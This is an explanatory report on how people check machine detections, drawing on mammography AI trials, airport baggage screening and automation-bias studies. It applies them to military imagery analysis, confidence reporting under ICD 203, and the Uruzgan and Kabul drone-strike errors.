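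*Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) followed 43 American clinics from 1998 to 2002. Seven of them adopted computer-aided detection software. The table compares the results with those of two later studies. The d' values are calculated from the published rates.

| Study | Cancers detected, without and with software | Healthy women called back, without and with software | d', without and with software |
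|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton, seven clinics before and after | 80.4%, 84.0% | 9.8%, 12.8% | 2.15, 2.13 |
| Lehman, US clinics, 2003–2009 | 87.3%, 85.3% | 8.6%, 8.4% | 2.51, 2.43 |
| Gommers, Swedish trial, 2021–2022 | 73.8%, 80.5% | 1.5%, 1.5% | 2.81, 3.03 |

The rows are not comparable, because the American studies counted cancers that appeared within a year of screening and the Swedish trial counted those that appeared within about two years.

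In Fenton's seven clinics, the change was almost exactly what a lower criterion would produce. Radiologists called back more women, both with and without cancer, and were no better at telling them apart. The rise in the share of cancers detected was not statistically significant, while biopsies went up by a fifth. According to NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), radiologists had to consider about 2,000 false marks for every real cancer the software marked. The invented launcher detector raised about 105 false alerts for each true one at its low threshold. Radiologists evidently dismissed nearly all the software's false marks, but they accepted enough to do harm.

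Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, examined 625,625 later mammograms and again found no benefit. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the result. The 107 radiologists who worked both ways detected 83.3 percent of cancers with the software and 89.6 percent without it. They may have treated the absence of a mark as evidence that an area was normal. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if the software had left it unmarked. They also advise caution about their own comparison, which comes from a subgroup, and the study did not randomly assign mammograms to be read with or without the software.

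The same generation of software did better as a substitute for a second person. In England, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) randomly assigned 31,057 women to two readers, one reader with software, or both procedures. Among women who had both, the two procedures detected almost the same share of cancers, but one reader with software called back slightly more women. A detector of middling quality helps one person working alone more than it helps a team.

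### How the Swedish trial divided the work

The largest randomised test of newer software, which uses neural networks, is the Swedish MASAI trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each examination, or to screening with software. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*.

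The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also flagged the riskiest 1 percent of examinations, and radiologists had instructions to call back the women in that group unless the finding was obviously false. The software circled suspicious spots on examinations that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were supposed to read the images before switching on the circles.

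At least one person therefore read every examination, and the software's score determined only how many did. Only 7.2 percent of examinations scored 10, so the radiologists did 61,248 readings, 44 percent fewer than the 109,692 in the other group.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's final results in January. Screening with software detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for ordinary screening, with the same rate of false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common in the software group, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial met its main aim, which was to show that the new procedure was not much worse than the old one.

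The 80.5 percent needs careful interpretation because it is the share of cancers that were detected at screening rather than appearing later. Screening detected 338 cancers with software and 262 without it, while about 82 and 93 appeared later. The software group therefore had 76 more cancers detected at screening but only about 11 fewer afterwards, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have appeared within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused any harm, and the trial cannot show which ones.

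The results are still much better than those of the first generation, partly because the software has improved. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, software working alone detected 9.3 cancers per 1,000 women, while the first human reader detected 7.5. The software would have called back 6.5 percent of women, compared with 5.5 percent for the reader.

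The Swedish procedure probably helped too. Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the scores to create what they call a beneficial bias, making them more cautious about calling women back when cancer was unlikely and more willing to when it was likely. Setter and colleagues had suggested doing the same for radar analysts. The radiologists did not simply follow the scores, since they called back only 38.9 percent of the women in the extra-high-risk group. But the trial tested the scores, the circles and the second reader together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also involved only 16 radiologists and one make of X-ray machine.

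### An alert only after the reader says "normal"

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany. AI software identified the most suspicious 1.5 percent of examinations but showed no warning until the radiologist had made an initial judgment. If the radiologist judged one of these examinations normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to reconsider.

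Among the 260,739 women whose radiologists used the software, 3,959 examinations were suspicious enough for an alert. In 2,233 of these, a radiologist judged the examination normal and then saw the alert. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts they saw, called back 541 women and found 204 cancers, or one for every 11 alerts shown. This is the closest there is to a large test of the idea that imagery software should show a box only after an analyst has passed over that location. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

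The software also put a "normal" tag, which radiologists could see from the start, on the least suspicious 57 percent of examinations. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations, compared with 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. They still found 20 cancers among about 155,000 tagged examinations. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, detection would have been 16.7 percent above that of ordinary screening instead of 17.6 percent, and call-backs would have fallen by 15 percent. This is the best published case for a filter. But the radiologists who found the 20 cancers were reading quickly and had already seen the "normal" tag, so the software probably missed more than 20.

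The German comparison is also less reliable than the Swedish one because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some read the tagged examinations with it, then switched to another program for the difficult ones. The researchers, some of whom work for the software's maker, corrected for this statistically.

### What happens when the software is wrong

These large studies measure the average effect of software that is usually right, while smaller experiments isolate the effect of its errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

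| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The figures compare different mammograms, not the same ones with and without a suggestion, so those with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read. The radiologists may also have learned to trust the suggestions because the first ten were all right, although 30 percent of the later ones were wrong.

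*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) avoids the first problem because its nine readers assessed the same brain scans with and without detection software. Inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of a set of scans as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23 percent when the software falsely marked an aneurysm on those scans. The share fell from 60 to 47 percent among moderately experienced readers and did not change among the most experienced. Each group had only three readers, so one expert who resisted the software's suggestions could account for much of the difference between groups.

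Experts seem to have less protection against the software's misses than against its false marks, which they can examine and reject. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten readers from Britain's breast-screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, which appears to describe the same work, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 to 39 percent when the software wrongly suggested that nothing was there. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

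Correct software also changes where people look. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues compared the eye movements of radiologists reading mammograms with and without software. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* summarises the study as finding that radiologists with software looked longer at the lesions, covered less of the breast, and were more accurate. This attentional tunnelling had a good outcome, but the outcome would be bad if a cancer lay in the part of the breast they no longer looked at.

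People can also be tougher on a machine than on a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed boxes drawn by either another radiologist or software. All the boxes looked alike. The odds of overturning a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the software. Distrust of machines can't fully explain this, since the reviewers didn't know the source in half the cases. The software's errors were probably also easier to recognise. Telling reviewers the source raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6 to 19.1 percent. But the final decisions were less accurate when the first opinion came from the software (80.8 percent compared with 85.0), because it had raised more false alarms than the reviewers removed.

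### X-rays of baggage

An airport X-ray machine measures how much of its beam passes through a bag at two energies. The ratio gives a rough idea of the material, which the software uses to colour the image, usually orange for organic substances such as food and most explosives, and blue for metal. Newer machines are CT scanners, which X-ray the bag from all sides and calculate the density of each small part. Detection software raises an alarm when a part has the density and composition of an explosive. Some harmless foods are similar enough to explosives to trigger the alarm.

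Airports usually use this software as a filter for hold baggage. For cabin baggage, they have traditionally used it as a cue, where the software draws a frame around anything that might be an explosive.

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested professional screeners on simulated cabin baggage. The detection software helped little with complete bombs, which the screeners mostly recognised without it. It helped more with bare explosive, which has no wires or detonator to make it recognisable. Yet the screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on the difficult targets, relying on visual inspection to reject alarms based on a measurement they could not make by eye. An imagery analyst could likewise dismiss a detection from radar or infrared data because the displayed image does not show what the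 detector picked up. Swabbing or searching the bag is a better way to check such an alarm, as is consulting an image from another sensor in the analyst's case.

A baggage experiment also tested whether false alarms hurt performance more than misses only because people notice them more easily. Rice and McCarley (2011), in *Effects of Response Bias and Judgment Framing on Operator Use of an Automated Aid in a Target Detection Task*, removed that difference by showing the aid's result for each bag as a text message, followed by a second message with the right answer. People still did worse with an aid that gave false alarms than with an equally reliable one that missed weapons. The gap narrowed when the alarms were worded more neutrally, so that a false one looked less like an outright mistake. A label such as "check here" may therefore hurt an analyst's performance less than "launcher" when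 the box is wrong.

### Artificial threats in real bags

Real bombs are very rare in baggage, so airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts the X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message that the threat was artificial if they reported it, or that they missed it if they let the bag through. As a result, screeners see threats more often, get immediate feedback, and leave a record of their performance.

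Research on rare targets suggests that this should raise the hit rate, mainly by making people readier to report a threat. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested part of the idea on 125 newly trained American officers in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. The officers first searched simulated bags without feedback, and at most 5 percent of the bags contained a threat. They then searched a block of bags with feedback, and half of those contained one. When threats became rare again, the officers detected more of them than before and needed less evidence to report one (a lower criterion). It is less clear how long the benefit lasts, and nobody can measure the effect on real bombs because there are too few.

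The record builds up slowly. If a screener finds 80 of 100 inserted threats, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71 to 87 percent. At one insertion in every 50 bags, those 100 insertions take 5,000 bags. The measured hit rate also covers only the kinds of threat in the image library. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including body searches, so they don't measure X-ray screening alone. But they show how poorly a system can do against people trying to beat it.

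Inserting launchers into satellite images would be harder than inserting weapons into X-rays of bags. X-rays pass through objects, so software can produce a convincing image by combining how much of the beam the bag and the weapon each let through. A launcher inserted into a photograph must hide the ground behind it and have the right shadow, blur and tracks. In a radar image, it also needs the right echoes from its surroundings. If those details are wrong, analysts might learn to spot the forgery instead of the launcher. The software would also have to reveal every insertion before the analyst sent out the report, or a commander could be briefed on an artificial launcher.

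### How much carries over to military imagery?

Breast and baggage screening differ from imagery analysis, and from each other, in several ways that affect the results.

| | Breast screening | Baggage screening | Military imagery |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common targets are | Roughly 5 to 8 in 1,000 women | Real bombs almost never, inserted ones regularly | Varies greatly and is often unknown |
| What settles an alarm | Further tests, often a biopsy | A search of the bag | Another image or source, if there is one |
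| How misses come to light | Often through illness | Through inserted images and covert tests | Often never |
| Views | Standard positions | Fixed machine, jumbled contents | Many angles, sensors, seasons and terrains |
| Time for each image | Usually under two minutes | Seconds, with a queue waiting | Seconds for live video, much longer for stills |
| Opponent | None | Hides the weapon | Hides, moves and sets out decoys |

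The gap in prevalence greatly affects how often an alert is right. In the Swedish trial, three in ten of the women whom radiologists using software called back had cancer. If analysts using software had the same hit and false-alarm rates but only one image tile in 10,000 held a launcher, about one in 190 of their launcher reports would be right.

Tests with too many targets can also mislead in another way. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, researchers gave radiologists 758 past examinations, half of them with cancer. In normal screening, radiologists had detected 61 percent of those cancers and raised false alarms in 2 percent of the healthy cases. In the test, they detected 81 percent and raised false alarms in 33 percent. With software calibrated for normal screening, they detected 75 percent and raised false alarms in 14 percent. If cancers found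 were the only measure, the software would seem to have made the radiologists worse, although radiologists with software found more cancers in the Swedish trial. A trial with a launcher in every second scene could be equally misleading about how a detector would affect analysts at work.

Without good ground truth, an armed force could not count the targets everyone missed the way the Swedish trial did. Exercises, inserted images and audits could give only a rough substitute.

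Feedback may explain part of the Swedish success. The software group had 20 percent more cancers detected than the other group among the first 80,000 women, and 29 percent more in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the software as they saw what happened to the women they called back. The increase could also be chance, since *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the early difference was not quite statistically significant. Analysts who seldom hear the outcome would have less chance to learn when to trust the detector. These trials also don't show whether radiologists' unaided skill fades, as research on colonoscopy suggests it might.

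Breast images are unusually uniform. Radiographers take two standard views of each breast, and the Swedish trial used a single model of machine. The German study found a benefit with machines from five makers, so software can handle some variety. But two makes of X-ray machine differ much less than a desert in summer and a forest under snow. A score that reliably sorts mammograms for reading by one or two people could send the wrong satellite images to a single reader unless engineers recalibrated it for each region.

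An analyst of still images, much like a radiologist, has time to reread a doubtful case or take it to a consensus meeting. The Swedish and German procedures would therefore suit that analyst quite well, but they would not suit a video analyst, because a truck may be gone before a delayed alert appears. Baggage screening is closer in pace to video analysis, but a screener can stop the belt, while an analyst who pauses a live drone feed misses what happens next.

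Mammography is least useful as a guide to dealing with an opponent, because tumours do not adapt to detection software. An army can buy a commercial detector, photograph its own launchers from above and adjust the camouflage until the detector no longer marks them. The detector's average miss rate is then a poor estimate of how often it will miss those launchers.

Decoys cause the opposite error, and breast screening does offer a hint about it. In Sossavi and colleagues' study, reviewers removed 63 percent of the software's false marks on large harmless calcium deposits, which are easy to recognise, but only 21 percent of those on harmless masses, which look more like cancer. A good decoy is built to resemble a launcher, so an analyst who checks the detection by eye may well confirm it.

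## How does an analyst check a detection and report confidence in it?

An analyst who checks a detection only by looking inside the box relies on the same pixels as the detector, so a good decoy may fool both. A useful check adds information the detector did not have. There appears to be no public official procedure for checking machine detections, but NGA's *GEOINT Professional Certification* (2025), an exam outline for imagery analysts, covers most of the skills such a procedure would need: researching a site's history, using reports from other sources, working with several types of sensor, and understanding how an adversary's behaviour can mislead.

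In this made-up example, a detector has drawn a box around an object in a forest clearing and labeled it "missile launcher" with a score of 0.82.

### Checking the object in the clearing

If time allows, the analyst should first look at the clearing without seeing the label or the score, and write down what the object appears to be. Otherwise the analyst's answer is likely to shift towards the detector's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists moved their estimates roughly halfway towards the software's, whether or not the software was accurate, although more experienced pathologists seemed to move theirs less. In this case the analyst writes "long vehicle, possibly a timber lorry".

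The analyst then lists the features that support the label, which here are four axles and a long cylindrical load. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the detector probably relied on the same features, and many of the lorries it mistakes for launchers will share them. The analyst also lists what should be there but isn't. Launchers often travel with support vehicles, and none is visible. Their absence matters less if the trees could hide them.

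Earlier images show whether the object is new. One from two days before shows an empty clearing, and fresh tracks now lead into it, so the object is not a wreck or a storage tank that has stood there for months.

The analyst next looks for evidence from another sensor or another kind of source, because a second photograph may repeat the first one's error. For example, a thermal image from the same night might show a warm engine. Two detectors trained on the same images are not independent sources, and neither are two reports based on one image.

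The analyst has to check separately for decoys and look-alikes, because most features that fit a launcher also fit a good decoy. For each alternative, the analyst asks what evidence would distinguish it from a real launcher. A cold object would suggest a decoy, but a warm one could still be a decoy with a heater inside.

A second analyst then examines the images without knowing the detector's label or the first analyst's answer. If the second analyst knew either, agreement would be much weaker evidence. The second analyst answers "launcher or timber lorry", so the lorry remains a serious possibility.

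The detector's boxes can draw attention away from unmarked ground, so the analyst also searches the area around the clearing for a second launcher that the detector may have missed. The analyst finds no other launcher, but does find a timber yard 600 metres away.

### Adding up the clues

Bayes' rule shows how much each clue should change the analyst's confidence in each explanation. The analyst multiplies each explanation's current probability by the chance of seeing the clue if that explanation were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent.

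An analyst starts with the detector's record. Suppose the detector has raised 50 earlier alerts in this region with scores near 0.82, and follow-up showed that 20 were launchers, 25 were lorries and 5 were decoys. A model card, a short document on a model's training and test results, would be a natural place for this record. Whitworth said in 2025 that NGA had set criteria for its own model cards.

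| Clue | Chance of seeing it with a launcher / lorry / decoy | Probability afterwards of launcher / lorry / decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's record at this score | – | 40% / 50% / 10% |
| Four axles and a long cylinder | 90% / 30% / 90% | 60% / 25% / 15% |
| No support vehicles in view | 50% / 90% / 90% | 45% / 34% / 20% |
| New arrival with fresh tracks | 80% / 40% / 40% | 63% / 23% / 14% |
| Warm engine | 60% / 50% / 30% | 70% / 22% / 8% |
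| Timber yard nearby | 20% / 30% / 20% | 63% / 30% / 7% |

The analyst ends up with a 63 percent chance of a launcher. No analyst would know these chances so exactly, and 50 alerts is a short record. Finding 20 launchers in 50 alerts is compatible with a true share of 28 or 54 percent, which would make the final figure about 50 or 75 percent. Multiplying also assumes that the clues are separate pieces of evidence, but fresh tracks and a warm engine both show that a vehicle arrived recently, so the table counts some evidence twice.

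If the analyst rejects the detection instead, the record should give the reason, such as "timber lorry, later seen unloading at the yard". The next person to examine the clearing then knows what the first one saw, and engineers can use the example for retraining. Pierson notes that examples of non-targets often matter as much as examples of targets. "Rejected as a lorry" should be a different entry from "could not tell", because doubtful answers distort later measurements. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports such a distortion in a study of people reading knee X-rays with AI. They seemed to accept the AI's errors in 15.6 percent of cases, but the figure fell to 11.4 percent when the researchers left out ambiguous images, and to 7.8 percent when they also used an independent radiologist's answers as the standard.

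### The words for likelihood and confidence

American analysts have to report a judgement like this in standard terms. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets these terms in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts who express a likelihood must use one of two sets of words, and the directive strongly encourages them not to mix the two.

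| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the basis for a judgement is, including the amount and quality of the sources and how well the analyst understands the subject. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. In the report on the clearing, the analyst might therefore write: "The object is probably a missile launcher. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because ordinary and thermal images support it but we have seen no support vehicles."

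The directive also calls for the age of the information, possible deception, plausible alternatives, and signs that would change the judgement. In this case, the report should mention the timber lorry and the decoy, and add that a launcher would be more likely if support vehicles arrived.

Analysts have had more trouble with confidence than with likelihood. The US National Intelligence University (2024), in a paper dating from 2019, found that the directive's 2007 version left confidence levels undefined, that agencies used different criteria, and that most reports seemed to use "moderate" by default. After senior readers complained of confusion, Robert Cardillo, who later ran NGA, told analysts writing for the president in 2013 to put likelihood and confidence in separate statements. The current directive includes that rule but still doesn't define high, moderate or low.

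The university's paper also points out that likelihood and confidence can't be entirely independent. It makes little sense to say that one country will "almost certainly" invade another and then express low confidence in that judgement. Similarly, a single blurred image could not support the claim that an object is almost certainly a launcher.

### Why the score cannot go straight into the report

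Under Directive 203, a score of 0.82 would fall in the "very likely" band, but only 40 percent of earlier alerts like this one were launchers, which falls in the "unlikely" band. Calibration would correct the number to 40 percent, but it would still leave out the tracks, the thermal image and the timber yard, which the detector did not use. The score also measures only how well the object matches training examples of launchers, while a commander wants to know whether it is a working launcher and whose it is.

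The score doesn't measure confidence as the directive defines it either, because it doesn't account for the quality of other sources or the chance of deception. Palantir's high, medium and low confidence labels are easy to confuse with that kind of confidence, because intelligence reports use almost the same words for the strength of an analyst's evidence. A reader could mistake a "high-confidence detection" for a judgement that analysts have thoroughly checked.

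Printing the raw score next to the analyst's judgement may also be unwise. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents assessed breast images alongside AI risk estimates, some of which were wrong. When the estimate was wrong but the residents classified the case correctly, they still changed the recommended care to follow the software 19.4 percent of the time. A commander who reads "probably" beside "0.82" might similarly act on the number.

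Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, sensibly recommend that British intelligence keep the final assessment understandable to non-specialists and provide details of a system's performance and limits on request.

### What official guidance exists

Published documents largely support Pierson's complaint that analysts have little official guidance on confidence scores and machine uncertainty. Even NGA's December 2025 exam outline has no objectives that mention machine detections or their scores.

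The most relevant American rules are in Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Staff remain accountable for analysis that uses AI, and they must be able to challenge and reject its findings. Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. Agencies must also audit their systems and give users a way to report poor performance. The directive says AI should let staff meet the standards in Directive 203, but its policy rules don't explain how to turn a detection score into one of Directive 203's terms. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center (2024) suggested re-examining Directive 203 to make sure it still suits analysts who use AI tools.

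In Britain, Hughes and colleagues called for standard terms for AI-related uncertainty and for a rule on when to tell readers that AI contributed to an assessment. Their study, for the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals agency GCHQ, drew on interviews, focus groups and an exercise with senior officials. The officials were more willing to trust AI to identify an event than to explain its cause, and their trust increased when sources that did not use AI agreed. This supports looking for a second source, although the study measured officials' trust rather than the accuracy of the assessments.

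NATO also has to combine different countries' detectors. In Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026), Major General Paul Lynch, the alliance's intelligence policy chief, imagines a commander who receives contradictory reports from two allies, each based on a national model. Lynch called in May for agreed standards on how countries document their models, how they label AI-enabled products, and which confidence thresholds are usable in which situations. Even with a common threshold, the allies would need to test both models on the same images and share the error rates, because a confidence score of 0.82 can mean different things for two models.

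The people who write these rules will have little evidence about what helps analysts. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, noted while planning research on this that it is still unclear how analysts use uncertainty information from large AI models, or how that information affects their trust.

### Is a human check a safeguard?

Officials often say that human review makes fast targeting software safe. In a March 2026 statement quoted in *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, disputed that this is enough at a congressional hearing in September. She said that an approval button does not demonstrate control, because the person pressing it may lack the time, information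 or ability to challenge the software (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Experiments in radiology suggest that human checks catch many machine errors, but that people judge an image much less accurately after seeing a wrong machine result than they do alone. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* compared how the same radiologists read chest X-rays with and without software. Without it, they missed 2.7 percent of abnormalities. When the software wrongly reported no abnormality, they missed between 20.7 and 33 percent, depending on how the researchers presented its result, so they still caught at least two-thirds of the software's misses. They were much worse at rejecting its false alarms. They raised false alarms in 51.4 percent of cases on their own and in at least 80.5 percent when the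 software wrongly reported an abnormality. The study was a small pilot, and the high false-alarm rate without software suggests that the images were difficult.

According to *Show me the evidence* (2026), designers have tried two main ways to make people check more critically. One is to explain the software's answer or show how certain it is, and the other is to make people weigh the evidence themselves.

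Heat maps are a common way to explain software's output for an image. They colour the parts of the image that most affected the output. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, radiologists reading mammograms consulted heat maps frequently, often before they looked at the software's suggestion. But the size of their errors did not differ significantly between the experimental groups. Overall, they were right 78 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, and wrong 72 percent of the time when it was wrong. This too was a pilot study, so it could have missed a modest benefit. A heat map of the clearing might highlight the long cylinder, but it would not show whether the cylinder was a missile or a load of logs.

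An explanation can make people agree with the software more often without making them more accurate. Suppose 80 of 100 detections are right. An analyst who accepts 68 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones agrees with the detector 76 times and is correct 80 times, counting the 12 wrong detections rejected. If heat maps lead the analyst to accept 72 right ones and 12 wrong ones, agreement rises to 84, but the analyst is still correct 80 times. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore argues that agreement is a poor measure, and defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

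Making people answer first also has drawbacks. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this on 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the software's answer were less likely to agree with the software, whether it was right or wrong, so answering first did not make them better at judging when it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Answering first didn't lengthen the task, however, so lack of time may be a weaker objection to the method than it seems.

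People may also defend a first answer to protect their reputation. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people classified images and could change their answer if the software disagreed. Some kept their own worse answers because they cared how others would see them. An agency that logs every changed answer can trace the detector's influence, but analysts may become reluctant to change their minds if they think supervisors will judge them poorly for it. The blind second reader is useful here because that person has no earlier answer to defend.

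### A thousand decisions an hour

The time available may limit checking more than the choice of method does. Probasco reported in 2024 that US Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour about choosing and dismissing targets, and Whitworth repeated the goal in 2025. At that rate, one person checking alone would have 3.6 seconds for each decision, and ten people dividing the work would have 36 seconds.

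| People checking | Seconds per decision | Seconds for each reader if two people check every decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | – |
| 5 | 18 | 9 |
| 10 | 36 | 18 |
| 20 | 72 | 36 |
| 50 | 180 | 90 |

The 18th Airborne Corps' targeting cell had about 20 people, not all of them imagery analysts. If five of them checked detections at a rate of 1,000 decisions an hour, each decision would get 18 seconds. Radiologists in the German screening study spent a median of 30 seconds on an ordinary mammogram, and they were not comparing satellite passes or looking for decoys. If the full procedure for the clearing took ten minutes, maintaining that rate would require 167 people working without a break.

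The figure is a goal, not a measured rate, and it may not mean 1,000 full checks. Analysts may have verified many of the targets earlier, and they can dismiss some detections at a glance. If 900 decisions took five seconds each and the other 100 took ten minutes each, 18 people could do the work. If the quick decisions were all dismissals, the main risk would be overlooking a real launcher. If they included approvals, a false detection could become a target after five seconds of human attention, which is hard to reconcile with "high-quality".

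Extra time helps only if analysts use it to get new evidence. In the image-classification experiment, people took 14 seconds on average, and those who spent longer on an image were no more accurate. In the clearing, the analyst got most of the information the detector lacked from the earlier image, the thermal image and the surrounding area. Software that automatically displayed all of these beside each box could make a short check considerably more useful, and might help more than another explanation of the score.

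## What has gone wrong when imagery interpretation led to strikes?

When a strike kills civilians, investigators sometimes reconstruct what people saw on the screen, what they said about it and what the commander heard. In two of the best-documented American cases, in Uruzgan in 2010 and Kabul in 2021, people misread drone video, and machine detection played no part in the error.

### The convoy in Uruzgan

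Before dawn on 21 February 2010, three vehicles were driving towards a village in southern Afghanistan where US special forces were operating. A Predator drone followed the vehicles for more than three hours. Its pilot and sensor operator sat in Nevada with a coordinator who read the chat messages. Video analysts in Florida, called screeners, interpreted the footage and typed what they saw into the chat. The pilot radioed their reports to a controller on the ground, who told the special forces commander.

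The Los Angeles Times published parts of the crew's conversation in 2011. When the screeners typed that at least one child was near a vehicle, the sensor operator swore, asked where, and doubted that anyone would have children out at that hour. The pilot asked why the screener hadn't written "possible" child, and complained that screeners were quicker to report children than rifles. The crew later radioed that the screeners saw 21 men of military age, no women and two possible children. In further exchanges, the description changed from children to adolescents, and then to a single adolescent. The controller remarked that a boy of 12 or 13 with a weapon was just as dangerous.

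The crew read other ambiguous behaviour the same way. When the travellers stopped to pray, the crew took it as a sign that they were Taliban. By the time helicopters attacked, the convoy had turned away from the soldiers. Estimates of the number killed range from 15 to 23, and the passengers included women and children.

Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated for the US military, blamed the Predator crew's inaccurate and unprofessional reporting and criticised command posts that had failed to question it. The screeners had seen at least some of the important details, but their warning got weaker as it passed from person to person, and the commander received a description that fitted an attack.

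### The white car in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and many more Afghans at Kabul airport, a US drone followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city for about eight hours. Intelligence reports had linked such a car to another planned attack. The team watching saw the driver pick up a computer bag and load containers, and took them for explosives. The containers probably held water. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) records that the strike that followed killed ten civilians, including an aid worker for a US charity. The aid worker was the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, and seven of the others were children.

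The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reported in November 2021 that mistakes in carrying out the strike combined with confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Once the team believed the car belonged to a bomber, they saw ordinary errands as preparations for an attack. Said also found that people involved in the strike did not share all the information they had. He found no violation of the law of war.

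The video showed a child at the compound about two minutes before the missile launch. Said thought the child was easy to miss unless the viewer was looking for one. He recommended sharing information better, reviewing how teams check for civilians before a strike, and giving someone the job of challenging the team's assumptions.

### Which of these errors could a detector have reduced?

The child in the Kabul footage is the strongest case for using a detector. Everyone was watching a car, but software that drew a box around every person could have marked the child without anyone looking for one. This would have helped only if the software ran live, the child was large enough in the picture to detect, and someone had the authority to stop the launch in the time left.

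A detector would have helped less with the car itself. It could have labelled the Corolla correctly in every frame for eight hours, and each correct label might have made the team more confident in its target, even though the labels contained no information about the driver. White Corollas are very common in Kabul, and software that counted them across the city could have shown the team that a match was weak evidence. A camera also could not see what was inside the containers.

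In Uruzgan, a detector could have helped preserve the screeners' observation. A box around a small figure, stored with its time and place, could have gone straight to the commander without a sceptical crew having to pass it on. But most detectors label people only as "person". One trained to recognise children would have had to do so from a few pixels, and if its score had fallen just below the alert threshold, the crew could have taken the lack of an alert as proof that the screeners were wrong.

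A rifle detector could have made things worse. Suppose it wrongly marked a rifle on each person once every 100 minutes, on average. With 25 people in view for 200 minutes, it would have produced about 50 false alarms. A crew already complaining that nobody was calling out rifles might well have accepted some of these alarms as real.

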